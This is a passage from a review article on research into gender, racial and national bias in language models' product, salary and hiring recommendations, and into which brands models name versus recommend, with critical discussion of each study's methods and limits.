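In its guesses, Gemma 3, the best of the five models, associated computer hardware, steering wheels and shaving products with men, and bras, skin serum and cookware with women. Luca and colleagues compared such associations with what the men and women had bought. Many were accurate, including bras with women and some electronics with men. But the odds of having bought a lift kit, which raises a vehicle's body, were almost ten times as high for women as for men, and the odds for a DVD player were about six times as high. The models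 associated both products with men. They also associated medical supplies with women, though men were more likely to have bought them.

The lift kit example is striking but weak evidence. The analysis includes categories with as few as 33 entries, so a few buyers can determine which gender a product is associated with, and among many categories a few will look surprising by chance. The models also judged whole purchase histories, so if a woman bought a lift kit along with brake pads and a socket set, the model may have guessed "male" because of the other items. Comparing the complete lists gives stronger evidence. The Jaccard overlap between the models' lists and the real one was 0.57 to 0.62 for products associated with men but only 0.46 to 0.50 for products associated with women, so the models were less accurate about what women buy.

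The researchers then told the models to give an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, which changed the explanations much more than the guesses. Gemma 3 now associated socks and home organisers with men, and tea and backpacks with women, but its new list for women also included face makeup and skirts. It had first guessed that one man was female, citing his purchases of shoes, sunglasses and perfume. With the instruction, it guessed male and cited his trousers. Across the five models, however, the F1 score fell by only 0.008 on average, and the models made no guess for between 2% and 7% of requests. Apparently, they could still use much the same evidence while describing it more cautiously.

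None of the models recommended anything in this experiment, so it shows only that a purchase history can trigger a gender stereotype, not whether the stereotype would affect the next suggestion. Someone's last 272 purchases predict what they might buy next far better than a guess about their gender does.

### Earlier conversations

Chat histories reveal less about a user than one might expect. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added a new question to the end of tens of thousands of real conversations from people who had stated their gender, ethnicity and other details. The questions covered subjects such as medical care, legal rights and what salary to ask for in a new job, and the researchers compared the answers of three open models. None of the questions were about products, but the same mechanism applies when a chatbot recommends a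 laptop after a conversation about travel.

Differences between groups were often statistically significant but very small. On the yes-or-no questions, the two groups furthest apart differed by 0.75 to 2.5 percentage points on average, depending on the subject, and never by more than 5. Suggested salaries differed by at most $571 between groups. Individual conversations differed much more, by as much as 50 percentage points on the yes-or-no questions and $20,000 in suggested salary.

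The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess the user's gender and ethnicity from each conversation. For gender, its F1 score was 0.59, against 0.50 for always guessing the most common answer. For ethnicity, it scored 0.68, below the 0.73 for always guessing the most common answer. Most of the influence on the advice came from the topic of the earlier conversation. Women and men talk about slightly different things, so topics can carry a small group difference into the answers even if the model does not infer the user's gender.

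Neplenbroek and colleagues used one conversation at a time. A service that remembers months of chats, along with a name and a few purchases, has far more information about the user. Neither this study nor OpenAI's tested product recommendations under those conditions, although many people now use chatbots this way.

### The gender and race of authors

A model that selects media also affects whose work people see. For *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues collected 10,000 Twitter (now X) posts by 1,000 people who had given their gender, race and other details in a survey. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repeatedly chose ten out of 100 posts to recommend. In the basic version, the models received only the text of the posts.

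Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o mini all gave Black authors less than their share, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o mini slightly favoured women. The task mattered more than the model. When the researchers asked for controversial posts, men's share exceeded the baseline by 11.5 percentage points, but the gap almost disappeared when they asked for popular or engaging ones.

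Part of the difference arises because the models strongly favored long, opinionated posts about news and social problems, which some groups write more often than others. When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only for Claude. The gender differences shrank but remained for all three models, perhaps because the measured features don't capture everything that distinguishes the posts.

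Adding likes and follower counts generally made the inequalities larger. Telling the models each author's actual gender and race as well changed very little, so hiding the authors' identities would leave most of the skew in place. In the film tests, by contrast, a sentence about the user did shift the list. A model may treat a user's gender as a clue to what the user wants, but an author's gender gives it little reason to prefer one post to another.

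## How gender and race change job and hiring recommendations

Jobseekers can ask a chatbot which jobs would suit them and what salary to request, and employers can ask the same model which applicants to interview based on their CVs. Gender and race affect both answers, often in opposite directions. In recent tests, models advised women to ask for less money than equally qualified men, yet many were slightly more likely to pick a woman's CV than an identical one from a man.

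### Which job, and for how much money

*The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of job advice, examined which jobs ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA recommended to people of different genders and nationalities. Both models consistently suggested low-paid jobs to Mexican workers and tended to suggest secretarial work to women.

Later studies mostly measure advice about pay, where the size of a bias is easy to quantify. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, what salary a user should request in an interview. The user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status, and named a junior or senior post in one of five fields in Denver. The model had to reply with only a dollar figure. The researchers repeated every request 30 times and compared the groups in pairs, such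 as men with women or refugees with expatriates. Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men, and mostly suggested lower salaries for refugees than for expatriates.

A more traditional test, in which models were told to answer exam questions as a member of one of these groups, would have missed this. Only 2 of its 720 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When models marked a user's answers, all the significant gender gaps favoured women. The models accepted women's answers more often, even when those answers were wrong.

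The largest study of salary advice, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), collected 86,000 answers about job negotiations from newer models. In the main experiment, with 80,000 answers, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. The names were all typical of white Americans, so the experiment did not test the effect of race.

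These gaps are large in dollars but hard to notice in a single conversation, because the answers also vary a lot for the same gender. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the figures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman in roughly 54% to 65% of pairs.

Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 terms a candidate could negotiate. The odds that a model gave remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the gap for parental leave was almost as large. For stock options, the odds were 1.6 times as high for men as for women. In a separate experiment with open-ended advice, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice for women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice for men. Born and colleagues then asked 500 US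 adults which of the 25 terms suited a breadwinner and which a caregiver. The more suited to a caregiver respondents rated a term, the more the models favoured it for women, with a correlation of 0.71.

The models' recommendations of flexible hours to women were guesses, since none of these users had mentioned children or preferences, although women may, on average, care more about flexibility. Preferences are a weaker justification for suggesting lower salaries to women, since few people prefer less money. A lower figure may be sensible caution if employers react badly to women who ask for a lot, but a good adviser would explain that risk and let the woman decide.

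Born and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, post-training or the way models generate answers. They also did not test whether women who receive the lower figure then ask for less.

### Names, dialect and age in hiring

An employer with thousands of applications may first screen them with an embedding model rather than a chatbot. The model turns each text into a list of numbers. Software then compares each CV's list with the job advert's, usually by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists point in nearly the same direction. The CVs most similar to the advert go on to the next stage.

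Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models. They added 120 first names to 554 CVs and made more than three million comparisons between the CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models' selections significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests and female names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst, and in some comparisons the models favoured the other group in every test. These percentages are shares of tests rather than of applicants, so they show how consistent the bias was but not how many interviews an applicant would lose.

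Part of the bias may come from how common a name is. In one set of names, chosen to reflect the US population, the white names occurred about 5.5 times as often as the Black ones in the open corpus Dolma. When Wilson and Caliskan tried different ways of matching names by frequency, the choice of method could change whether white or Black names were preferred in most tests. A model may thus favour a familiar name much as it may favour a familiar brand. This would still disadvantage applicants with unusual names, but it makes the 85.1% a poor measure of racial associations alone. The name also mattered more on short CVs, where it makes up more of the text.

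Dialect can reveal a writer's race without a name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or standard American English. They had the models match the writers with jobs, without mentioning race in the prompts. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

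The models were less likely to associate speakers of African American English with any of 84 occupations, and the jobs they did associate with these speakers had less prestige. Cook, soldier and guard were among the closest matches, while psychologist, professor and economist were among the most distant. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the result. The experiment used tweets and did not include qualifications that could have outweighed the effect of dialect.

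Gender also affects the CVs that models write. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations under male and female names of similar popularity and perceived age. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In GPT-2 Large, an older model, the jobs and roles most associated with men were also the ones most associated with older age.

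The researchers then had GPT-4o mini score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age added 0.04 points more for a man than for a woman, which comes to 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. The model had written different careers for men and women before it scored them, so this was not a swap test. The results still show how a woman who asks for a first draft of her CV could get one that makes her look younger and less experienced than she is.

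### Newer models that favour women and Black candidates

The largest swap test of screening decisions produced very different results for current models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in name and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. They used real entry-level job postings and tested each model on 24,024 pairs for race and twice as many for gender.

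GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in the field experiment with large US employers on which Gao and colleagues based their study. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 tested for gender significantly favoured men. The table gives the gaps for five models in percentage points, with a minus sign where the Black or female names did better.

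| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance. Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps is significant, and Gemini's racial gap and Gemma's gender gap are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. The largest reversals in the whole test were 3.01 points in favour of Black names (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence is much stronger for the later pattern than for the earlier one.

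Other methods have produced similar results. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 1,336 pairs of a CV and a job description. The models explained their reasoning before deciding whether to interview the candidate. The researchers looked for details that changed the decisions but were usually missing from the models' explanations. Every gender bias they found favoured women, and every racial bias favoured Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

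The advantage does not extend to everyone. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men with comparable qualifications. Averages for all women and all Black candidates would hide this pattern. The audit *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also compares CVs with and without names, which reveals effects that a comparison of men with women would miss. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower with any name, male or female, than without one, while a version of Claude scored a well-qualified candidate higher with any name.

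### What could reverse the direction

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit the simple explanation that models repeat their training text's association of men and white people with better jobs, but the later results do not. Newer models still learn from web text full of stereotypes about gender, race and work, so these stereotypes alone cannot determine which candidate a model prefers. Post-training, the wording of the prompt and the format of the task could all change which group a model favors.

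*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the study that best separates the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. The researchers tested 29 models on pairs of CVs from 177 occupations, with 70,800 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had different qualifications, and a separate block in each CV stated gender, race and whether the person had a disability. Among post-trained models, being a woman raised the odds of selection by an estimated 13% and being Black raised them by 8%, while having a disability lowered them by 6%. In experiments with human employers, by contrast, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and women received 4% more than men.

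For ten of the post-trained models, the researchers could also test the pretrained version. They report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. These numbers sound enormous because the starting values were tiny. Converted into the chance of winning against an equally qualified rival, the results look like this:

Women against men: from about 50.6% to 53.2%

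Black against white candidates: from about 50.5% to 52.4%

In this test, the pretrained models therefore already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, and post-training strengthened that preference. Besides the old stereotypes, the training text may contain passages such as employers' statements that they welcome applications from underrepresented groups. Such passages could explain the preference, though nobody has traced it to them.

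Post-training also increased the influence of education, experience and skills, by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random, which hides any preference. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew by only about 10% to 50%. Much of the fivefold increase may therefore come from models learning to choose decisively. This makes no difference to a rejected applicant, but it would weaken the claim that post-training specifically teaches models to favour certain groups.

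A second comparison of this kind found a less consistent effect, which suggests that post-training can reverse a bias but often doesn't. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of ten open models, with 121,600 decisions per version. They indicated race and gender through names and age through graduation dates. On average, post-training raised the chances of Black and female candidates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, close to the shift in Wang, Shen and Thaler's results, but most of that average came from a few models. Pretrained Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had penalised Black candidates by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training almost eliminated the penalty in Gemma 3 and turned it into a 1-point advantage in Granite 4. Without these two models, the racial shift was practically zero. The gender shift fell to 0.5 points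 without one outlier, Nemotron Nano 3.

How post-training changes hiring recommendations is uncertain. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined 110,295 safety-related examples from the post-training of Olmo 3. Conversations that advocated equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Disabled candidates were also the ones whose chances post-training reduced. This fits the idea that a model learns to favour the groups defended in its training examples, but three groups in one family of models are weak evidence.

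Post-training seems to have much less effect on reactions to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the traits that the models openly attributed to African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The traits they attributed to people who wrote in African American English stayed very negative, at −1.15 and −1.03, and the difference was not significant. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that dialect biases also persisted in Llama 3 and Mistral 7B after further training on human preferences. An applicant might therefore gain from the name on a CV and lose from the dialect of a cover letter, although these experiments did not test the two cues together.

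The wording of job adverts can also affect models' judgements. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which job adverts in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT carried this emphasis into its judgements of candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated adverts from a jobseeker's point of view. Adverts with coded wording, which discourages some groups without naming them, scored 0.73 points lower on a ten-point scale even when the prompt didn't mention race. When it did, the models rated these adverts lowest as Black personas, while their ratings as women and men of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points.

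GPT-5.4-mini's results in two of the studies are the clearest sign that the task matters. The model had no significant gender gap when Gao and colleagues used it to screen candidates, but it recommended higher salaries to men when Born and colleagues asked it for advice. Perhaps choosing between applicants resembles the discrimination cases in post-training examples, while a question about pay does not. This could also explain why GPT-4 rejected stereotypes in Bai and colleagues' study but still assigned Julia the wedding workshop. To test this explanation, researchers would need to give both tasks to pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models, with names in some prompts and stated identities in others, and none of these studies did all of that.

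### How a small difference grows on a shortlist

How much a gap of one or two points in a score matters depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a model scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally qualified, but gives one group an average of 72 and the other 70. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Employer interviews everyone above | Favoured group | Other group | Ratio |
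|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 540 | 460 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 36 | 23 | 1.6 |

With a cut-off of 71, about half of all applicants get an interview, and the favoured group has a modest advantage. With a cut-off of 90, only 59 of the 2,000 applicants get one, and members of the favoured group are almost 60% more likely to be among them. The bias in the scores is the same in both cases. The relative advantage grows because a bell curve falls steeply at its upper end, so a small shift to the right increases the number of people above a high cut-off by a larger proportion. The same is true whether the model prefers men or women.

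Models may also give many applicants the same score, and then the rule for breaking ties determines who is selected. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and a preference for one position in the prompt had effects as large as the demographic ones. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore introduce a bias that doesn't come from the model's associations. Bone and colleagues avoided this by placing each tested candidate first in half the trials and second in the other half.

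A rejected applicant can normally try elsewhere, but trying elsewhere helps less if other employers use models with the same preferences. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of their ten models chose the rival in more than half of the trials. Post-training raised the share of candidates shut out from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Age accounted for most of that range, with averages of 14.5% for younger candidates and 20.1% for older ones.

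## Which brands models name from memory, and why

When a shopper asks for a cordless drill, a model without web search has to supply the brands from memory, whereas an employer who submits CVs gives it the candidates. The usual explanation for which brands it names, how often each appears in the training text, accounts fairly well for which brands a model rates as famous but less well for which ones it recommends.

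### From mentions to fame

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of randomly chosen people, places, organisations, works of art and products in the complete training corpus of the open Olmo 3 models, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens. They counted each entity's name and its variants, except ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States. From 5,000 entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, or 2,000 in all.

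They then asked two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which entity in a pair was more popular. They converted the answers into a score for each entity using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that an entity with score a beats one with score b with probability a / (a + b). A product that scores 3 should therefore win three out of four comparisons with one that scores 1.

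The larger model's scores had an average rank correlation with exposure of 0.795, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For products, the correlation was 0.722. The smaller model's correlations were 0.737 on average and 0.645 for products.

The choice of entities inflates these figures. A model that ranked all 200 heavily mentioned products above all 200 rarely mentioned ones, but ordered each group at random, would still average a correlation of 0.75. The larger model's correlation for products was only 0.43 within the heavily mentioned group and 0.48 within the rarely mentioned one. Exposure therefore predicts well whether the model treats a product as well known or obscure, but it predicts much less well how the model orders the well-known ones, which are probably the brands that compete for a place on a short list.

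Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than real popularity, which they measured by views of Wikipedia pages. Their main table doesn't show this, because it compares each measure only with exposure and leaves out the correlation between the models' judgements and Wikipedia views. Wikipedia views also correlate with exposure, at 0.755 on average. Famous things get written about, so exposure and real fame are hard to separate without changing the training text and retraining the model.

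The experiment also asked the models what is popular, and they may know that a brand is popular without recommending it.

### Naming a brand and recommending it

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) compared four ways of asking models about brands. In September and October 2026, he asked 102 models to name a brand, choose one, recommend one, or recommend some and then answer "Which one would you pick?" The requests covered 42 categories, from soda to cloud computing.

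| Request | Categories where the models' most common answer differs from the brand they usually name | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend some, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

The models usually said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they recommended Brooks. They also named Chrome but recommended Firefox, and the same difference appeared with Delta and Singapore Airlines, Walmart and Aldi, and WhatsApp and Signal. The models mostly named market leaders, but mostly recommended smaller brands with an enthusiastic or specialist following.

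In these tests, fame helped a brand get onto a model's recommendation list but did little to get it picked from that list. The brand that a model usually named appeared in 83% of its lists and came first in 60% of those. But the model picked it from only 37% of the lists that included it, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw.

Smaller brands in general did not gain, because the models largely agreed on the replacement. The most common brand made up 76% of answers when the models named a brand, and between 60% and 69% when they chose, recommended or picked one. For example, a running shoe maker other than Nike or Brooks gains little from the switch. The requests were very short and gave no details about the shopper, unlike many real ones.

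### The same names for different shoppers

Rienecker and colleagues used more natural requests in their test, ChoiceEval, which has 2,070 questions on ten topics, including electric cars, hotel chains and universities. GPT-4o wrote the questions for nine types of consumer, such as people on a tight budget or those who care about sustainability. In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 these questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

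On average across topics, the brand or place that each model recommended most was among the first five recommendations in 71.2% of Gemini's answers, 75.9% of GPT-4o's and 70.3% of DeepSeek's. Tesla appeared in about 90% of answers on electric cars, regardless of the model or the type of consumer the question suited. All three models recommended Marriott more than any other hotel chain, but the share of answers that included it ranged from 42.5% for DeepSeek to 77.2% for GPT-4o.

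Some of these rates are high because an answer can name five brands and the market has few large makers. DeepSeek named Samsung in all its answers on smartphones, but this isn't good evidence of bias, since almost any sensible list of five phone makers would include Samsung.

The researchers also compared how often the models recommended American, European and Asian entities, using a log ratio:

log ratio = ln [ (US recommendations + 0.5) / (European recommendations + 0.5) ]

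The log ratio is 0 if both regions get the same number of recommendations, positive if the United States gets more and negative if Europe does. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids a division by zero. The researchers calculated the log ratio for each type of consumer and then averaged the results. Raising e to the power of the average converts it back into an ordinary ratio. For GPT-4o's hotel recommendations, the average was 1.17, and e^1.17 ≈ 3.2, so American chains appeared about 3.2 times as often as European ones. The table shows the converted ratios for six topics.

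| Topic | GPT-4o, US to Europe | GPT-4o, US to Asia | DeepSeek, US to Europe | DeepSeek, US to Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 11 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Laptops | 143 | 2.1 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 5.5 | 15 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The largest ratio in this table is the least informative. Few shoppers could name a European laptop maker, so a fair list would contain hardly any. When the European count is near zero, the 0.5 added to each count largely determines the ratio. For example, 71 American laptops and no European ones give 71.5 / 0.5 = 143, but adding 0.1 instead would give 711. The American-to-Asian ratio, which compares American brands with rivals such as Lenovo, Asus and Acer, was only 2.1 for GPT-4o and not significantly different from 1 for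 Gemini.

The other topics give better evidence of an American tilt. Rienecker and colleagues point out that four of the ten largest running shoe brands by sales are American, three are European and three are Asian, and that a leading world ranking puts five European and four American universities in its top ten. The models mostly recommended American brands and universities. The comparison for weekend trips is weaker because it uses the cities with the most international visitors. People usually spend a weekend closer to home, and a model asked in English may answer as if home is in the United States.

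The researchers also overstate the tilt when they write that the ratios for GPT and Gemini approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in all comparisons. Many were between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1, and for smartphones GPT-4o recommended Asian brands more often than American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had a smaller tilt overall, but not between American and European hotel brands or between American and Asian running shoe brands.

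### Global and local brands

Models' preference for one country's brands can reverse when users mention their own country. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, tested GPT-4o and three small, now dated open models. In one experiment, the models completed sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks or electronics. Some sentences named a brand, such as Nike or the Nigerian shoe brand Jmofs, and the models chose a positive, neutral or negative word to describe it. Others gave the word, and the models chose the brand. All four models tended to link global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones.

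Limited exposure to names like Jmofs can't fully explain the association, because it grew stronger in seven of eight comparisons when the researchers replaced the names with "global brand" or "local brand". When GPT-4o had to choose a brand to fit a word, the correlation rose from 0.058 to 0.570. The models had apparently learned something unfavourable about local brands as a category.

Yet when users gave their country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price, GPT-4o chose the local one 75% of the time on average. It chose local shoes, clothes and drinks at least 99% of the time, but local electronics less than 2% of the time. Two of the other models also mostly chose local brands, while Gemma 7B chose global ones 77% of the time. Marketing researchers call the influence of a product's home country the country-of-origin effect.

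In another experiment, a user asked GPT-4o to suggest gifts for a friend in a rich country and a friend in a poor one. It suggested a luxury brand for 98.9% of the friends in rich countries and 2.0% of those in poor ones, although the prompt allowed the same suggestion for both. Asking about both friends together probably encouraged the model to treat them differently, as Bai and colleagues' questions about Julia and Ben did. Asking about one friend at a time might produce a smaller gap.

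### Household names that models leave out

The results of Malthouse and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that models recommend the most famous brands. They told six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, that they were looking for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food or a boat cruise. Each request allowed up to five brands and gave no further details. They repeated each request 40 times with each model, which produced 1,200 lists.

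DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 drill lists, and Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared in none. No model named L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI Co-op for hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips for coffee makers. Because each list was limited to five brands, these omissions may look more absolute than they are. The same five brands filled every drill list, so a brand only slightly less probable than Ryobi could be missing from all of them.

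How readily a brand comes to mind (its salience) explained few of these choices. The two most salient cruise lines, Carnival and Royal Caribbean, ranked near the top, but so did Viking, with a salience of only 70, while Disney Cruise Line, with 111, hardly appeared. For drills and jackets, the models leaned towards more expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx, but Malthouse and colleagues didn't find this in the other three categories.

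The comparison with salience has two weaknesses. Salience figures exist mainly for leading brands, so the comparison leaves out the difference between well-known and unknown brands, where Mozafari's team found most of the effect of exposure. Some figures are also old, such as those for drills, which date from September 2022, well before any of the six models came out.

Interest on the web was a better predictor. Across 82 brands, the researchers compared prominence in the lists with Google searches, online conversation, news coverage, Wikipedia views and advertising. Because these measures overlap a lot, the researchers used ridge regression, which keeps estimates stable when predictors are closely related. Searches were the strongest predictor, followed by online conversation, and the other three added little. The search measure counted searches for the brand together with the product, such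 as a brand's drills, so a company's fame for something else didn't count.

One plausible reason is that websites review and compare the products people search for. Those pages would put a brand's name near phrases such as "best cordless drill", which a television advertisement doesn't do. Malthouse and colleagues warn that they can't infer causes from their data, and they did not examine any training text. Researchers could test the idea with Olmo 3 by counting how often each drill brand appears in its training corpus, both overall and in advice, and then asking the model to recommend a drill.

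*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* lies between the two positions. Across 47 companies in five industries, company size, usually measured by annual revenue, had a rank correlation of 0.635 with how often three chatbots named the company. The link was clear for financial technology and business software, but the results for the other three industries were too uncertain to rule out there being no link. McKinsey was only the sixth largest of the ten consulting firms but appeared in 73% of answers, almost as many as Deloitte, the largest.

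In every industry, recommendations were less concentrated than revenue. This does not necessarily mean that chatbots help small companies, because one answer can name five firms while a customer usually pays only one. One of the three chatbots searched the web, so the figures don't reflect memory alone. The author also works for a company that analyses brands' visibility in AI answers.

### Knowing a brand without recalling it

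A model may leave a brand off a list because it learned nothing about the brand, or because the request doesn't trigger what it learned. Malthouse and colleagues distinguished between these explanations for Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, which no model had recommended when given only the product category.

For each product, the researchers first wrote 20 requests describing a shopper whom the brand might suit. One described a teacher who took students on field trips and wanted a tough, affordable waterproof jacket, "practical, not trendy". Each of the six models answered every request twice. The researchers then used "positioning probes", which are requests with language taken from the brand's own marketing. The table shows the share of lists that included the brand.

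| Request | Craftsman | L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| Description of a suitable shopper | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Language from the brand's marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models had evidently learned about both brands, but they didn't link "hiking jacket" strongly enough to L.L.Bean. This can happen when a brand appears often in the training data, but mostly near words that shoppers don't use. Suppose, for example, that "hiking jacket" occurs in 10,000 passages of a corpus, and 100 of them mention L.L.Bean. Some phrases from the company's catalogue occur in only 200 passages, but 150 of those mention it. A model that matches these figures gives L.L.Bean a probability of 1% after "hiking jacket" and 75% after the catalogue phrases.

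The probes make the models' knowledge look more useful than it is, because a phrase that only L.L.Bean uses nearly names the company. A high rate also doesn't show that the model has accurate information about the jackets. The researchers chose two brands they knew the models had left out, so the percentages may not apply to other brands.

The second row of the table matters most to shoppers because it resembles what they might ask. In that row, a detailed request helps some brands far more than others. A narrow category can help even more. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, the specialist program Follow Up Boss appeared in every answer about customer software for estate agents, ahead of much larger general providers such as HubSpot.

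### What post-training adds

Parikh's results suggest that models learn two separate things from training text: which brands are well known and which ones people recommend. The pretrained version of Tulu 3, an open model, continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. People who write about browsers may mention Chrome often and still advise their readers to use Firefox.

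Post-training then strengthens the preference for the brand associated with advice. Parikh tested three open models after each stage of training, using the 26 categories in which the brand that most models name differs from the brand that most models pick from a list. He gave each model a list of these two brands and a third, and measured how likely it was to pick each of the two. After pretraining, the models favoured the brand that most models pick over the one that most models name with a probability of 54% to 63%, and training on example answers changed this only a little. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then raised it by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 11 in Tulu 3 and 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B. The final stage left it about the same.

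The answer pairs contained almost no brand recommendations. Among the 260,000 used for Olmo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended the usual pick in one of these categories, and one in which the worse answer did. Training on these pairs also changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. When he asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after training on example answers and 67% after training on answer pairs, while the probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

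He suspects the models pick up brand preferences from other models that judge which answers are better during training. GPT-4o rated the pairs of answers used in one stage of Tulu 3's training, and that stage moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o favours. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 14 points, and he had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the pairs. A similar test on the two Olmo models, with Qwen 3 as the teacher, showed no clear effect.

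Another reason for caution is that all three models come from the same laboratory and share much of their training method. Also, when Parikh had Olmo 3 7B write out its picks, instead of reading them from the model's probabilities, the picks hardly changed until the final stage. The evidence that post-training changes brand recommendations is therefore stronger than the evidence about which stage changes them, or why.

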